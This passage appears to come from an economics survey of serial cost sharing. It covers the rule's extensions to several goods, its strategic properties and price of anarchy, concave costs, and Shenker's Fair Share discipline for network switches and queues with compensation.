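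There are therefore several extensions, and each gives up some property. Koster (1998), in *Multi-Service Serial Cost Sharing*, examines one that gives up additivity. It raises each agent's demand at a speed inversely proportional to that agent's marginal cost, so that all agents still waiting for more pay at the same rate. In the example, the departments pay 3.5 and 1.5 whichever unit of measurement they use. Koster proves that, under some regularity conditions, this is the only rule that satisfies scale invariance and self-consistency. Self-consistency applies to partial deliveries that cost each agent the same. If the group bills such a delivery first and treats the remaining demands as a new problem, the total bills must stay the same.

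The extensions that compare agents by their stand-alone costs must also specify how to scale down a demand for several goods. Téjédo and Truchon allow any increasing path, because a customer who buys gas in both summer and winter may prefer to give up summer gas first. They also show that rules using other bases for comparison satisfy the same axioms that earlier authors had used to characterize the stand-alone version, so those axioms do not determine how to compare different goods.

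The stand-alone bound carries over best, since Truchon and Téjédo extended it to several goods, for groups as well as single agents. In the example, the departments' stand-alone costs are 2 and 1, and both sets of bills are higher.

The unanimity cap is easier to violate because, with several goods, it has to match the agents' demands by stand-alone cost. The computing department's 1 day has the same stand-alone cost as 1 terabyte of storage, and providing both costs 3, so the department's cap is half of that, 1.5. It pays 1.5 under the rules based on costs, but 2.5 when the demands rise at the same speed and computing comes in shifts.

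When each agent wants several goods, the cap may also depend on what the others want. Calculating a gas customer's cap involves scaling the other customers' demands up or down along their own paths, so the cap can depend on whether the neighbours burn gas mostly in winter or all year. The customer therefore cannot work it out from its own demand alone. If each agent wants only one good, an agent who knows the cost function can work out its cap from its own demand, because it can calculate how much of each other good would have the same stand-alone cost.

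## What happens when agents choose their own demands

The comparisons so far took the agents' demands as given. In practice, an agent decides how much to ask for by weighing the value of another unit against the amount it would add to the agent's bill, and that amount depends on the sharing rule. A rule can therefore split every bill fairly and still lead a group to overuse its facility or give capacity to agents who value it less than others do.

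Suppose two agents share a cost of C(Q) = Q², where Q is their total demand. Each unit is worth 4 to agent 1 and 8 to agent 2. Each agent names a demand without knowing the other's, receives that amount and pays its share of the cost. Its net gain is the value of its units minus its payment. A pair of demands is a Nash equilibrium if neither agent could increase its net gain by changing its demand while the other's stays the same.

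Under the serial rule, agent 1, who has the smaller demand q_1, pays 2q_1². Its marginal cost is 4q_1, so it stops at 1 unit. Agent 2 pays the rest of the cost. Its marginal cost is 2Q, where Q is total demand, so it stops when Q reaches 4. Under the average-cost rule, each agent pays its demand times Q, so its marginal cost is Q plus its own demand. If agent 2 demands 4 units, agent 1's marginal cost is at least 4 at any demand, so agent 1 stays out.

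| | Serial rule | Average-cost rule |
|---|---|---|
| Demands | 1, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Payments | 2, 14 | 0, 16 |
| Net gains | 2, 10 | 0, 16 |
| Total net gain | 12 | 16 |

The largest possible total net gain is 16, reached when all four units go to the agent who values them most. The serial rule protects agent 1's gain of 2, which reduces the total net gain by a quarter.

### Solving the game from the smallest demand up

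The definition of a Nash equilibrium does not explain how agents would reach one. We can explain this more convincingly if the game is dominance solvable. One demand dominates another for an agent if it gives a higher net gain whatever the others demand. Suppose we delete all dominated demands, then any that become dominated as a result, and so on. The game is dominance solvable if only one demand per agent remains.

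In the example, an agent with q units pays between 2q and 4q per unit for a small increase, depending on the other agent's demand. Whatever agent 2 demands, agent 1 therefore does better with 1 unit than with less, and better with 2 than with more. Agent 2 likewise never asks for less than 2 or more than 4. Agent 1 therefore knows that its demand will not be the larger one, so its bill is 2q² and its best demand is 1. Agent 2 can work this out too, and asks for 3.

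The same reasoning works for larger groups. Suppose three agents share the cost Q² and value each unit at 6, 10 and 12. If each agent assumed that the others would match its demand, it would expect to pay 3q² for q units, and the three agents would ask for 1, 1.67 and 2 units. Agent 1's demand of 1 is final. Fixing it does not change what the other agents would pay for 1 unit or less, and it makes larger demands cheaper for them, so neither of them now wants less than 1. Agent 1's bill does not depend on how much more than 1 they demand. Agents 2 and 3 now want 2 and 2.5, so agent 2 asks for 2, and agent 3 then asks for 3. The equilibrium demands are therefore 1, 2 and 3, as in the running example.

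Moulin and Shenker proved in 1992 that the serial game is dominance solvable for every convex cost function, as long as the agents' preferences are monotonic and convex. An agent's preferences are monotonic if it prefers more output and smaller bills. They are convex if it likes a mixture of two combinations of output and payment at least as much as the worse of the two.

They also proved that, starting from the equilibrium, no coalition of agents can change its demands together so that some members gain and none lose. In the two-agent example, agent 1 can get more than 2 only if agent 2 asks for less than 1 unit. Agent 2's gain would then fall from 10 to less than 6.

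This result does not cover side payments or secret trades of units. If agent 2 paid 3 to agent 1 to stay out, agent 2 would gain 13 and agent 1 would gain 3. De Frutos notes that agents could benefit from averaging their demands, and therefore recommends the rule only where the group can easily monitor consumption. With demands of 1, 2 and 3, agents 1 and 3 pay 25 in total. If they each ask for 2 units and agent 1 gives one to agent 3, they pay 24 and agent 2 pays 1 more.

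### Why other rules can have several equilibria

Moulin and Shenker's third result is that serial cost sharing is the only smooth rule with a unique equilibrium for all such preferences. A rule is smooth if the shares change without jumps or kinks as demands change. The result covers only rules that treat agents alike, charge an agent more when it asks for more, and never pay an agent to take part.

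De Frutos restates the main step of the proof in terms of whose bill responds to whose demand. If agent 1's bill responds to agent 2's demand and agent 2's bill responds to agent 1's, some preferences produce more than one equilibrium. The same is true of longer cycles. Without cycles, at most one agent in each pair has a bill that responds to the other's demand. Since the rule treats agents alike, only the sizes of their demands can determine which agent that is. If it is always the agent with the larger demand, the result is the serial rule, and if it is always the one with the smaller demand, the result is the decreasing serial rule. Under convex costs, the ban on negative shares rules out the decreasing rule.

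The average-cost rule has such cycles, but it still has a single equilibrium in many cases. De Frutos cites a result by Alison Watts that the equilibrium is unique when costs are convex and extra money never makes an agent want less output or less money left over. The agents in the example satisfy this condition on preferences. The serial rule's advantage in uniqueness therefore depends on agents having less common preferences.

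The serial rule's strategic advantage over other rules also depends on the agents wanting the same good. Friedman (2000) showed in *Strategic Properties of Heterogeneous Serial Cost Sharing* that when goods differ, an extended serial rule still has a unique equilibrium, is dominance solvable and resists coalitions, but many other rules also have these properties.

Under the serial rule, agents also gain nothing by committing to a demand first. Suppose that each unit is worth 6.4 to agent 1 and 8 to agent 2. Under the average-cost rule, they ask for 1.6 and 3.2 units, and gain 2.56 and 10.24. If agent 2 can commit first, it asks for 4.8 units and gains 11.52, while agent 1 cuts its demand to 0.8 and gains 0.64. Under the serial rule, agent 1 asks for 1.6 units whether or not agent 2 commits first, because agent 2's larger demand does not affect agent 1's bill.

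Chen (2003), in *An experimental study of serial and average cost pricing mechanisms*, tested both rules in the laboratory with 484 participants. Pairs of players shared the cost Q² of their total demand Q, and each player chose a whole-number demand from 1 to 12. One player valued each unit at 16.1 and the other at 20.1. When the players knew all the payoffs, 89 per cent had learned to play the equilibrium by the eighth round under the serial rule and 81 per cent under average cost, a difference that is not statistically significant.

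In other sessions, the players knew only their own past choices and payoffs. With a new random partner in each of 150 rounds, they made the equilibrium choice 47 to 67 per cent of the time under the serial rule but only 15 to 17 per cent under average cost. They obtained 79 to 82 per cent of the attainable surplus under the serial rule and 61 to 66 per cent under average cost.

Chen attributes the difference to a property that only the serial game has. It still reduces to one outcome if players discard a demand only when its best possible result is worse than another demand's worst result. Players can learn which demands to discard from their own payoffs, without knowing what the others are doing. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Serial Cost Sharing Rule* also reports almost efficient allocations after some learning. Chen's efficiency figures apply only to the one pair of values tested.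 The serial rule's advantage in equilibrium is larger, for example, when both agents value the good equally and know the payoffs.

### What an agent can secure for itself

Because of the unanimity cap, an agent that asks for q units never pays more than C(nq)/n under the serial rule. It can therefore choose the demand that would give it the highest net gain if it paid exactly C(nq)/n, and be sure of gaining at least that much. This guaranteed gain is the most it could get if all n agents shared its tastes and the group treated them equally. The agent does not need to know anything about the others or expect them to play an equilibrium.

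In the two-agent example, serial cost sharing lets agent 1 guarantee itself a gain of 2, the maximum of 4q − 2q², and agent 2 a gain of 8, the maximum of 8q − 2q². In equilibrium they gain 2 and 10. Under the average-cost rule, agent 1 cannot guarantee itself any positive gain, because agent 2's demand can make even agent 1's first unit too expensive.

The stand-alone floor on payments limits gains in the same way. No agent can gain more than it would with its own facility, which is 4 for agent 1 and 16 for agent 2. Bogomolnaia and Moulin explain that the most the group can gain lies between the total unanimity gains and the total stand-alone gains. Here the group can gain at most 16, while the unanimity gains total 10 and the stand-alone gains total 20.

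Agent 2's gain of 16 under the average-cost rule is what it would have without agent 1. Whether this is acceptable depends on who owns the facility. If both own it equally, agent 1 can claim that it should not lose all benefit from the facility because agent 2 values the output more. The side payment of 3 would satisfy that claim without wasting surplus, but a rule that pays people to stay out gives them a reason to exaggerate their interest. The serial rule needs only the agents' demands, and agent 1's best choice is to demand 1 unit whether or not agent 2 knows agent 1's tastes.

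### The price of anarchy

The example's loss of a quarter of the surplus is not arbitrary. For a given cost function and number of agents, the price of anarchy is the lowest ratio of the surplus in equilibrium to the largest attainable surplus, over all the values agents might place on the good. A ratio of 1 means selfish choices lose no surplus. Moulin (2008) computed the price of anarchy for quadratic costs in *The price of anarchy of serial, average and incremental cost sharing*. Mosk-Aoyama and Roughgarden later found one proof that covers the serial rule, the average-cost rule and every mixture of the two. They assume that an agent's net gain is the worth of its units minus its payment, and that further units are worth no more than earlier ones.

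The worst cases occur when every unit is worth the same to an agent, as in the example. An equilibrium depends only on how much each agent values one more unit at that point. If agents valued earlier units more than this, they would already get the extra value in equilibrium, which would bring the ratio closer to 1.

In these cases the serial rule leads to the efficient total demand, because the largest user pays the full marginal cost of its last unit. The only loss comes from giving units to agents who value them less. Agent 1 values its single unit at 4, but agent 2 would value it at 8, so the loss is 4. If agent 1 asks for x_1 units, it must value each unit at 4x_1, and the loss is x_1(8 − 4x_1). This is largest at x_1 = 1, so the values of 4 and 8 are the worst case for two agents under the serial rule, and the price of anarchy is 12/16 = 0.75.

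The average-cost rule is efficient for those values, but not in general. Its worst case for two agents occurs when their values are 6.4 and 8. The agents then ask for 4.8 units in total instead of the efficient 4, and together gain 12.8, which is 80% of the possible 16. Under the serial rule, they would gain 13.44.

For n agents and a cost of Q², the price of anarchy is 4/(n + 3) under the average-cost rule and

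1 / (1 + 1/3 + 1/5 + ... + 1/(2n − 1))

under the serial rule. The next table compares these with the best mixture, in which the group splits a fraction θ of the cost by the serial rule and the rest by the average-cost rule.

| Number of agents | Serial | Average cost | Best mixture | Serial fraction θ in the best mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.750 | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.652 | 0.667 | 0.687 | 0.26 |
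| 4 | 0.597 | 0.571 | 0.623 | 0.38 |
| 10 | 0.469 | 0.308 | 0.481 | 0.59 |
| 40 | 0.354 | 0.093 | 0.358 | 0.74 |

(Mosk-Aoyama and Roughgarden print 0.595 for the serial rule with four agents, but their formula gives 105/176, or about 0.597.)

The serial ratio shrinks like 2/ln n in very large groups, so it falls far more slowly than the average-cost ratio. For groups of ordinary size, 2/ln n is much too high. With 40 agents it gives 0.54, while 2/(ln n + 1.96) gives the correct value, 0.354.

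The average-cost rule does badly in large groups because agents ignore most of the congestion they cause. If n agents value each unit at v, they ask for nv/(n + 1) units in total, almost twice the efficient total of v/2 when n is large. Ten such agents obtain 33 per cent of the attainable surplus. Under the serial rule they obtain all of it, because each agent's marginal charge equals the true marginal cost when demands are equal. The serial rule does worst when demands are very unequal, in the proportions 1, 1/3, 1/5 and so on.

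Harks and Miller (2011), in *The Worst-Case Efficiency of Cost Sharing Methods in Resource Allocation Games*, extended the average-cost bound of 4/(n + 3) to agents who use several facilities at once, such as the links of a network. The bound holds when each facility's average cost is a convex function of its use. For other convex costs, the guarantee drops to 1/n.

Much less is known about the serial rule for non-quadratic costs. Mosk-Aoyama and Roughgarden solved the case of two agents by relating it to a problem of drivers choosing between two roads. If X is the efficient total and agent 1 asks for x_1 units, the loss is x_1·[C'(X) − C'(2x_1)]. For a cost of Q³, the ratio can fall to 0.71, and it approaches one half as the power increases.

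For any convex cost, the equilibrium surplus is at least half the largest attainable surplus. On a graph of marginal cost, the largest attainable surplus is the area between the curve and a horizontal line at height C'(X). A rectangle of width 2x_1 and height C'(X) − C'(2x_1) fits inside that area. The surplus lost in equilibrium is half the rectangle's area, so it is at most half the largest attainable surplus.

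### Mixing the rules, or giving up the guarantees

Mixing the serial and average-cost rules can help because they undercharge the agents by different amounts for extra demand. At demands of 1 and 3 under the cost Q², the marginal cost is 8 per unit. At the margin, the serial rule charges agent 2 the full 8 but agent 1 only 4. The average-cost rule would charge 7 to agent 2 and 5 to agent 1, so it discourages the light user more and the heavy user less. The worst case for one rule is milder for the other, so a mixture does not do as badly in either.

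The gain is modest, largest for small groups and falling to about one percentage point with ten agents. To get it, the group gives up the unanimity cap. With demands of 1, 2 and 3, an equal mixture charges 4.5 to agent 1, above its cap of 3.

Some rules cover the cost exactly and lose no surplus at all. Moulin (2010), in *An efficient and almost budget balanced cost sharing method*, proved that this is possible for n agents if and only if the cost is a polynomial of degree n − 1 or less. So there is no such rule for two agents who share the cost Q², but there is one for three. It can charge agent i

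Q² − q_j² − q_k² − 4q_j·q_k,

where q_j and q_k are the other two demands. The subtracted terms do not depend on agent i's own demand, so another unit costs each agent exactly what it costs the group, and the agents choose efficient amounts.

For demands of 1, 2 and 3, this rule charges −1, 14 and 23. Agent 1 pays less than its stand-alone floor of 1, and agent 2 pays more than its unanimity cap of 12. An agent that demands nothing receives 2q_j·q_k, so people with no use for the facility have a reason to join the group. This rule is better than the serial rule if only the demands matter, but it is less attractive to an agent that wants to know its largest possible bill in advance.

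### Economies of scale

When costs are concave, each additional unit costs an agent less than the one before. An agent may then find a small demand and a large one equally good, and a slight change in the others' demands can make it switch between them. As a result, there may be no equilibrium.

De Frutos reports an example by Moulin in which the first 10 units cost 2 each and later units cost 0.5. The group uses marginal-cost pricing, which charges each agent the cost of the last unit for every unit it receives and splits any remaining cost equally. Agent 1 wants 2 units if agent 2 asks for at least 10, and nothing otherwise. Agent 2 wants to bring the total to 10, where the price drops. If agent 1 asks for nothing, agent 2 asks for 10 units, and agent 1 then asks for 2. Agent 2 responds by cutting its demand to 8, agent 1 drops out, and the cycle repeats.

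De Frutos proves that if costs are strictly concave and agents may have any convex and monotonic preferences, no smooth rule that treats agents alike and charges them more for larger demands always has an equilibrium. The 1992 results therefore do not carry over to either serial rule.

An equilibrium can still exist for narrower classes of preferences. Moulin's *Cost-Sharing under Increasing Returns* (1995) shows that when each agent's net gain is the value of what it receives minus its payment, the increasing serial rule always has an equilibrium, while the average-cost rule may have none. De Frutos proves that the decreasing rule always has one too.

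Suppose the marginal cost is 10 − Q, so the total cost is 10Q − Q²/2. When an agent already has q units, the next one is worth 11 − 3q to agent 1 and 12 − 3q to agent 2.

| | Increasing serial rule | Decreasing serial rule |
|---|---|---|
| Demands | 1, 1.5 | 1.5, 2 |
| Payments | 9, 12.88 | 12.88, 16 |
| Net gains | 0.50, 1.75 | 0.25, 2.00 |

Both rules produce a total net gain of 2.25, out of a possible 2.33, and differ only in how they divide it. Each agent could gain 0.5 if both had agent 1's tastes, and 2 if both had agent 2's. With economies of scale, an agent can gain no more than the amount for its own tastes, because the unanimity share is the least it can pay. The smaller agent reaches this limit under the increasing rule, and the larger agent reaches it under the decreasing rule. De Frutos finds that when all agents have the same preferences, both rules have the same equilibria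 and lose no surplus.

The decreasing game is solved from the largest demand down. If each agent expected the other to match its demand, agent 1 would ask for 1 unit and agent 2 for 2. Agent 2's demand is final because it is the larger. It makes agent 1's next unit cheaper, so agent 1 raises its demand from 1 to 1.5. If agent 2 asked for 2.2 units, agent 1 would want 1.6. Economists call demands that rise together in this way strategic complements. With strategic complements, an equilibrium exists, but there may be several.

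For example, suppose that the first 2 units cost 4 each and later units cost 1 each, and that two agents each value up to 3 units at 1.5 each. Under the decreasing rule, it is an equilibrium for neither agent to ask for anything, because an agent that asked for 3 units would pay 6 for units worth 4.5 to it. It is also an equilibrium for both to ask for 3 units. Each then pays 6 and loses 1.5, but an agent that dropped out would still pay 3 and get nothing.

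De Frutos proves that when there are several equilibria, the one with the smallest demands is the best for every agent and the only one that withstands coalitions. Here, both agents would gain by agreeing to ask for nothing. She expects agents who can talk to each other to settle on that equilibrium, but agents who cannot may end up at another.

Her condition for a unique equilibrium is that the value of further units falls faster than their price. It holds in the example with demands of 1.5 and 2, where the value falls by 3 per unit and the price by at most 2. For all convex preferences that meet the condition, the decreasing game is dominance solvable and no coalition can gain by deviating from the equilibrium.

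She also proves a counterpart to Moulin and Shenker's uniqueness theorem. For concave costs, a smooth rule that treats agents alike and never has more than one equilibrium must be one of the two serial rules. The converse requires the condition on values and prices, as the example with two equilibria shows.

Moulin applies the stand-alone test and a no-envy test to the equilibria of the increasing serial rule, the average-cost rule and a rule based on the Shapley value. The no-envy test requires that no agent prefer another's demand and bill to its own. Only the equilibria of the increasing serial rule pass both tests. The decreasing serial rule can fail the stand-alone test even in equilibrium, because an agent with no use for the good may still have to pay.

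## Sharing a queue

When several computers send data through one switch, or several people need the same machine, the cost they share is waiting time. An agent's use adds more to the others' wait when the others also use more, so the cost is supermodular and the serial rule keeps both guarantees. In the first model below, agents choose how much traffic to send and no money changes hands. In the second, each agent has one job, and those who wait receive money as compensation.

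### Packets at a switch

Shenker models a network switch as a single server that handles packets of data from n sources. The packets of source i arrive at random, following a Poisson process with an average of r_i per unit of time. The server needs one unit of time per packet on average, and its service times follow an exponential distribution. So r_i is also the fraction of the server's capacity that source i uses. A source's queue is the average number of its packets at the switch, including any that the server is working on. If the total load R = r_1 + ... + r_n is below 1, the total queue is

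g(R) = R/(1 − R).

This total is the same for every service discipline (the order in which the switch serves packets) that never leaves the server idle while packets wait. The discipline only determines whose packets wait, so it is a sharing rule for the cost function g, which is convex because each extra packet adds more to the total when the switch is busier.

Most switches traditionally served packets first in, first out. Packets from every source then have the same average delay. A source's queue equals its rate times this delay, so the total queue splits in proportion to the rates. This is the average-cost rule, and source i's queue is r_i/(1 − R).

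Suppose three sources send at rates 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4. The load is 0.7 and the total queue is 0.7/0.3, or about 2.333. Under first-in-first-out, the sources' queues are 0.333, 0.667 and 1.333. Fair Share, Shenker's alternative, divides the same total by the serial formula. If all three sent at 0.1, the load would be 0.3 and the queue 0.429, so each source's share starts at 0.143. Raising the two larger sources to 0.2 brings the load to 0.5 and the queue to 1. Those two sources split the extra 0.571 equally, which brings each to 0.429. Source 3's queue is that 0.429 plus the remaining 1.333, or 1.762.

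### How priorities produce the serial shares

A switch cannot set queue lengths directly, but it can choose which packets to send first. Fair Share sorts packets into priority classes. The top class, A, contains all the traffic of the smallest source and an equal amount from each other source. Class B contains the rest of the second-smallest source's traffic and an equal amount from each larger source, and so on.

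| Source | Rate | In class A | In class B | In class C | Queue under Fair Share | Queue under first-in-first-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | – | – | 0.143 | 0.333 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | – | 0.429 | 0.667 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.762 | 1.333 |
| All | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 2.333 | 2.333 |

The priorities are preemptive, so the server interrupts a packet as soon as one from a higher class arrives. Packets in class A therefore wait as if the other classes did not exist, and their queue is g(0.3) = 0.429. Each source contributes a third of the class's packets and so has a third of its queue. Classes A and B together wait as if class C did not exist. Their joint queue is g(0.5) = 1, which leaves 0.571 for class B, split equally between sources 2 and 3. The remaining 1.333 is the queue of class C, which contains only source 3's packets. Each priority class corresponds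 to one stage of the serial formula.

Under first-in-first-out, every packet spends 3.33 units of time at the switch on average. Under Fair Share, a packet spends an average of 1.43 units in class A, 2.86 in class B and 6.67 in class C. Half of source 3's traffic still gets through faster than under first-in-first-out, and only the part that exceeds the other sources' rates takes longer.

### Protection from heavy senders

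Shenker calls a discipline protective if source i's queue never exceeds r_i/(1 − n·r_i), whatever the other sources send. This bound equals g(n·r_i)/n, the queue source i would have if all n sources sent at its rate. It is the unanimity cap, as Shenker acknowledges in a footnote.

| Rate | Stand-alone queue (floor) | Fair Share | First-in-first-out | Unanimity queue (cap) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.111 | 0.143 | 0.333 | 0.143 |
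| 0.2 | 0.250 | 0.429 | 0.667 | 0.500 |
| 0.4 | 0.667 | 1.762 | 1.333 | none |

The cap exists only for sources that use less than 1/n of the capacity. Three sources sending at 0.4 would overload the switch, so no discipline can guarantee source 3 a finite queue. The cap matters most to the smaller sources when another source sends too much. If source 3 raises its rate to 0.6, the queues under first-in-first-out become 1, 2 and 6, while Fair Share leaves the first two at 0.143 and 0.429 and gives source 3 a queue of 8.43. If source 3 sends at 0.7 or more, all three queues grow without limit under first-in-first-out, but only source 3's does under Fair Share.

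No group of sources can have a shorter queue than it would have with the server to itself. Every discipline that keeps the server busy therefore respects the stand-alone floor, for groups as well as for single sources, and the choice of discipline matters only for the unanimity cap. No discipline can implement the decreasing serial rule, because it gives light users negative shares under convex costs and a queue cannot be negative.

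### What the discipline can do for self-interested senders

Earlier methods of controlling congestion relied on every computer running the same cooperative program. Shenker instead assumes that each source wants a higher rate and a shorter queue and picks the rate it likes best, and that the designer controls only the switch. Apart from the results on convergence, the theorems concern Nash equilibria. They cover disciplines that treat sources alike, have queues that respond smoothly to the rates, and meet the monotonicity conditions described earlier. This class includes first-in-first-out and processor sharing, in which the server divides its time among all waiting packets.

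No discipline in the class makes every equilibrium efficient. An allocation is efficient if no other feasible one would please some source more without pleasing another less. In an efficient equilibrium, a source that sends slightly more must lengthen its own queue by exactly as much as it lengthens the total. For any set of rates, there are preferences that make those rates an equilibrium, so this condition would have to hold everywhere. Source i's queue would then be g(R) − h_i, where h_i does not depend on r_i. Adding up the queues of all n sources gives

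(n − 1)·g(R) = h_1 + ... + h_n.

Differentiating both sides once with respect to each of the n rates makes the right side zero, because every h_i leaves out one rate. The left side becomes (n − 1) times the nth derivative of g, which is n!/(1 − R)^(n+1) and never zero, so the equation cannot hold. Moulin's later condition for efficient cost sharing also fails, because it requires the cost to be a polynomial of degree n − 1 or less and g is not a polynomial. Shenker notes that efficiency is possible if the sources can send the switch extra signals and the server sometimes stays idle on purpose.

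Within the class, an equilibrium can be efficient only if all sources send at the same rate, and every efficient allocation with equal rates is an equilibrium under Fair Share. First-in-first-out never has an efficient equilibrium. Suppose three sources each value a unit of rate at 8 and lose 1 for each packet in their queue. Under first-in-first-out, each sends at 0.25, has a queue of 1 and gains 1. Under Fair Share, each sends at 0.22, has a queue of 0.61 and gains 1.11, the most that all three can gain at once.

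Fair Share is also the only discipline in the class under which a source that has chosen its best rate never envies another, whatever the others are doing. It does not envy a smaller source because it could have matched that source's rate and had the same queue, but preferred its own. The queue would be the same because it does not depend on larger rates. A larger source sends more traffic, but the extra traffic adds to its queue at a marginal rate that starts at the level the first source already found not worth accepting and then rises.

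Under first-in-first-out, by contrast, the light sender envies the heavy one if it values each unit of rate equally. Every packet waits equally long, so if one packet is worth its delay, more packets at the same delay are better. In the example with rates 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, source 1's best rate is 0.1 if it values a unit of rate at 4.44. It gains 0.11, but would gain 0.44 with source 3's rate and queue.

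Sources also have to find the equilibrium, and Shenker studies what happens when they all adjust at once. Each source sees how its queue responds to small changes in its own rate and moves to the rate that would be best if the others kept their rates fixed (this is Newton's method). In the example with three equal sources under first-in-first-out, suppose all three send at 0.004 above the equilibrium rate of 0.25. Each cuts back by 0.01 without allowing for the others' cuts, so all three end up at about 0.244, which is 0.006 too low. The error has changed sign and grown by half, and it will grow again in the next round.

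The errors shrink with two such sources but grow with three or more. Shenker gives the factor as 1 − n, which is the limit for a nearly full switch. Under Fair Share, the sources settle one after another from the smallest up, as the agents did in the serial game. To a linear approximation near the equilibrium, all n sources settle within n rounds. Within the class, only Fair Share guarantees this.

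Fair Share also protects unsophisticated senders in two ways. If all sources use learning methods that eventually discard clearly inferior rates, they reach the unique equilibrium that Moulin and Shenker found, so a source gains nothing by adapting slowly to steer the others. The sources could instead tell the switch their preferences and let it compute the equilibrium rates, and no source would gain by lying.

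The unanimity cap alone is not enough to prove that only Fair Share is protective, because other rules also satisfy it, including the additive one that charged 3, 11.47 and 21.53 in the running example. Shenker also requires protection among the remaining sources when some rates are fixed. With agent 1's demand fixed at 1, agent 2 would pay 11 if agent 3 also demanded 2 units, so the additive rule's charge of 11.47 violates this stronger requirement.

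The uniqueness results also depend on the technical condition in the definition of the class. Shenker acknowledges that disciplines outside the class might have the same properties, but has found none.

### From Fair Share to fair queueing

Fair Share is a theoretical device. Its priority classes depend on the sources' rates, which the switch would have to measure. *Analysis and Simulation of a Fair Queueing Algorithm* (Demers, Keshav and Shenker, 1989) proposed a more practical method, fair queueing, which builds on an earlier suggestion by Nagle. According to Shenker, simulations showed that fair queueing divides throughput fairly, gives shorter delays to sources that use less than their full share, and protects against badly behaved ones.

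Parekh and Gallager (1993), in *A Generalized Processor Sharing Approach to Flow Control in Integrated Services Networks*, analyse the method as an approximation of an ideal server. At each moment, the ideal server divides its capacity among the sources that have packets waiting, either equally or in proportion to fixed weights. Because real switches send whole packets one at a time, the packet version simulates the ideal server. Whenever the line is free, it sends the packet that would finish first in the simulation if no more packets arrived.

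Suppose a packet that takes 3 units of time to send arrives at time 0, and a 1-unit packet from another source arrives at time 1. The ideal server would finish the short packet at time 3, but the packet version finishes it at time 4 because it has already started on the long one. Parekh and Gallager prove that no packet's delay relative to the ideal server exceeds the time needed to send one packet of the maximum length.

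With equal weights, the ideal server guarantees each of n sources 1/n of the capacity whenever it has packets waiting. Fair Share's cap exists below this same threshold. The two methods are not equivalent, though, and Shenker claims only that they share an intuition about insulating users from one another. In the example with three sources, suppose source 1 sends at 0.1 and the other two flood the switch. The ideal server works on source 1's packets at a third of its speed, so source 1 has an average queue of 0.3/0.7, or 0.43. That is three times its queue of 0.14 under Fair Share, which interrupts the flood whenever a packet from source 1 arrives. Fair queueing therefore keeps the light sender's queue finite but allows it to exceed the unanimity cap.

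Shenker's model covers one switch. Traffic that leaves a switch no longer follows a Poisson process, so the formula for the next switch's queue is only an approximation. Most of the results still hold under this approximation, but the one about envy does not, because the allocations of sources that use different routes are not directly comparable. The model also assumes that sources care only about average queues, although someone on a voice call may care more about occasional long delays.

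A more serious gap is that the model takes the list of sources as given. If source 3 in the example splits its traffic between two connections of 0.2 each, the switch sees four sources with rates of 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2. Source 3's total queue falls from 1.76 to 1.44, while source 1's rises from 0.14 to 0.17 and source 2's from 0.43 to 0.72. Under first-in-first-out, the split would not change any source's total queue. Shenker mentions parallel connections as a way of cheating on cooperative controls, and the same trick works against Fair Share unless the switch can tell who is behind each connection.

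### A waiting line with compensation

In the second model, n agents each need one day of work from a single server. Agent i loses x_i for every day until its job is done, including the day of the job. The total loss is smallest when the agents are served in decreasing order of x_i. If three agents lose 1, 2 and 4 per day, the smallest total is 4·1 + 2·2 + 1·3 = 11.

In this order, the most impatient agent loses 4, the next loses 4, and the last loses 3. Making each agent bear its own waiting cost would favour the impatient, who always go first, so the agents use money to share the total of 11. Bogomolnaia and Moulin show that this total is a supermodular function of the daily costs. An agent's type is now its impatience rather than a quantity it asks for.

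If all three agents had a daily cost of 1, the total would be 1 + 2 + 3 = 6, so each would pay 2. Raising the daily cost of the two more impatient agents to 2 adds 1 + 2 = 3 to the total, so each of them pays 1.5 more. Raising the most impatient agent's daily cost from 2 to 4 adds 2, since that agent waits only one day. The serial shares are therefore 2, 3.5 and 5.5.

The same calculation gives a simple formula for any number of agents. Number them from the most patient to the most impatient. At stage k, the n − k + 1 agents whose costs are still rising occupy the first n − k + 1 places in the line. Raising each one's daily cost by 1 adds 1 + 2 + ... + (n − k + 1) to the total, or (n − k + 2)/2 per agent. Agent i's share is the sum of (n − k + 2)/2 · (x_k − x_{k−1}) over the stages up to i, with x_0 = 0. Collecting the terms that contain each x_k gives

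share of agent i = x_i + ½·[(n − i)·x_i + x_1 + ... + x_{i−1}].

The bracket sums the smaller of x_i and x_j over all other agents j. So each agent bears the cost of its own day of service plus half the waiting cost in each of its pairs, where the more patient agent waits one day for the other. In the example, the agent with a daily cost of 2 bears 2 for its own day, half of 1 for its pair with the most patient agent and half of 2 for its pair with the most impatient one, for a total of 3.5.

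Both guarantees follow from the formula. The smaller of x_i and x_j is between 0 and x_i, so agent i's share is at least x_i, the stand-alone floor, and at most (n + 1)·x_i/2, the unanimity cap. In the example, the floors are 1, 2 and 4, and the caps are 2, 4 and 8. An agent's average place in a random line is (n + 1)/2, so the cap equals the loss the agent would expect if the group drew lots for the order and nobody paid anything.

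### Who pays whom

*A characterization of the Shapley value in queueing problems* (Maniquet 2003) obtains the same shares by taking the Shapley value of the smallest possible total cost. When the agents arrive in random order, each adds the cost of its own day plus, for every agent already there, the smaller of the two daily costs. Each other agent is already there half of the time, so the average payment is the serial share. *Cooperation in Queues* (Katta and Sethuraman 2006) uses this argument to derive the shares for jobs of any length. The Shapley value exceeded the unanimity cap in the running example, where the cost that arises between two agents keeps rising with the larger demand. It stays within the cap here because this cost is never more than either agent's daily cost.

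| Daily cost | Day of service | Loss from waiting | Serial share | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 5.5 | pays 1.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 3.5 | receives 0.5 |
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 | receives 1 |

Each agent pays everyone behind it half of that person's daily cost. The first agent pays 1 to the second and 0.5 to the third, and the second also pays 0.5 to the third. Raising the first agent's daily cost from 4 to 100 would not change these payments, because an agent's share does not depend on how far the others' daily costs exceed its own.

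Chun and Hokari (2007), in *On the Coincidence of the Shapley Value and the Nucleolus*, call this the minimal transfer rule and give a short proof that it equals the serial rule, which Moulin had already shown for a related scheduling problem. Their shares are lower by x_i because they do not count the day of service as waiting, but the payments are the same. They also prove that the rule coincides with the nucleolus, which keeps every group's total share as far as possible above its stand-alone cost, starting with the group whose share is closest to that cost.

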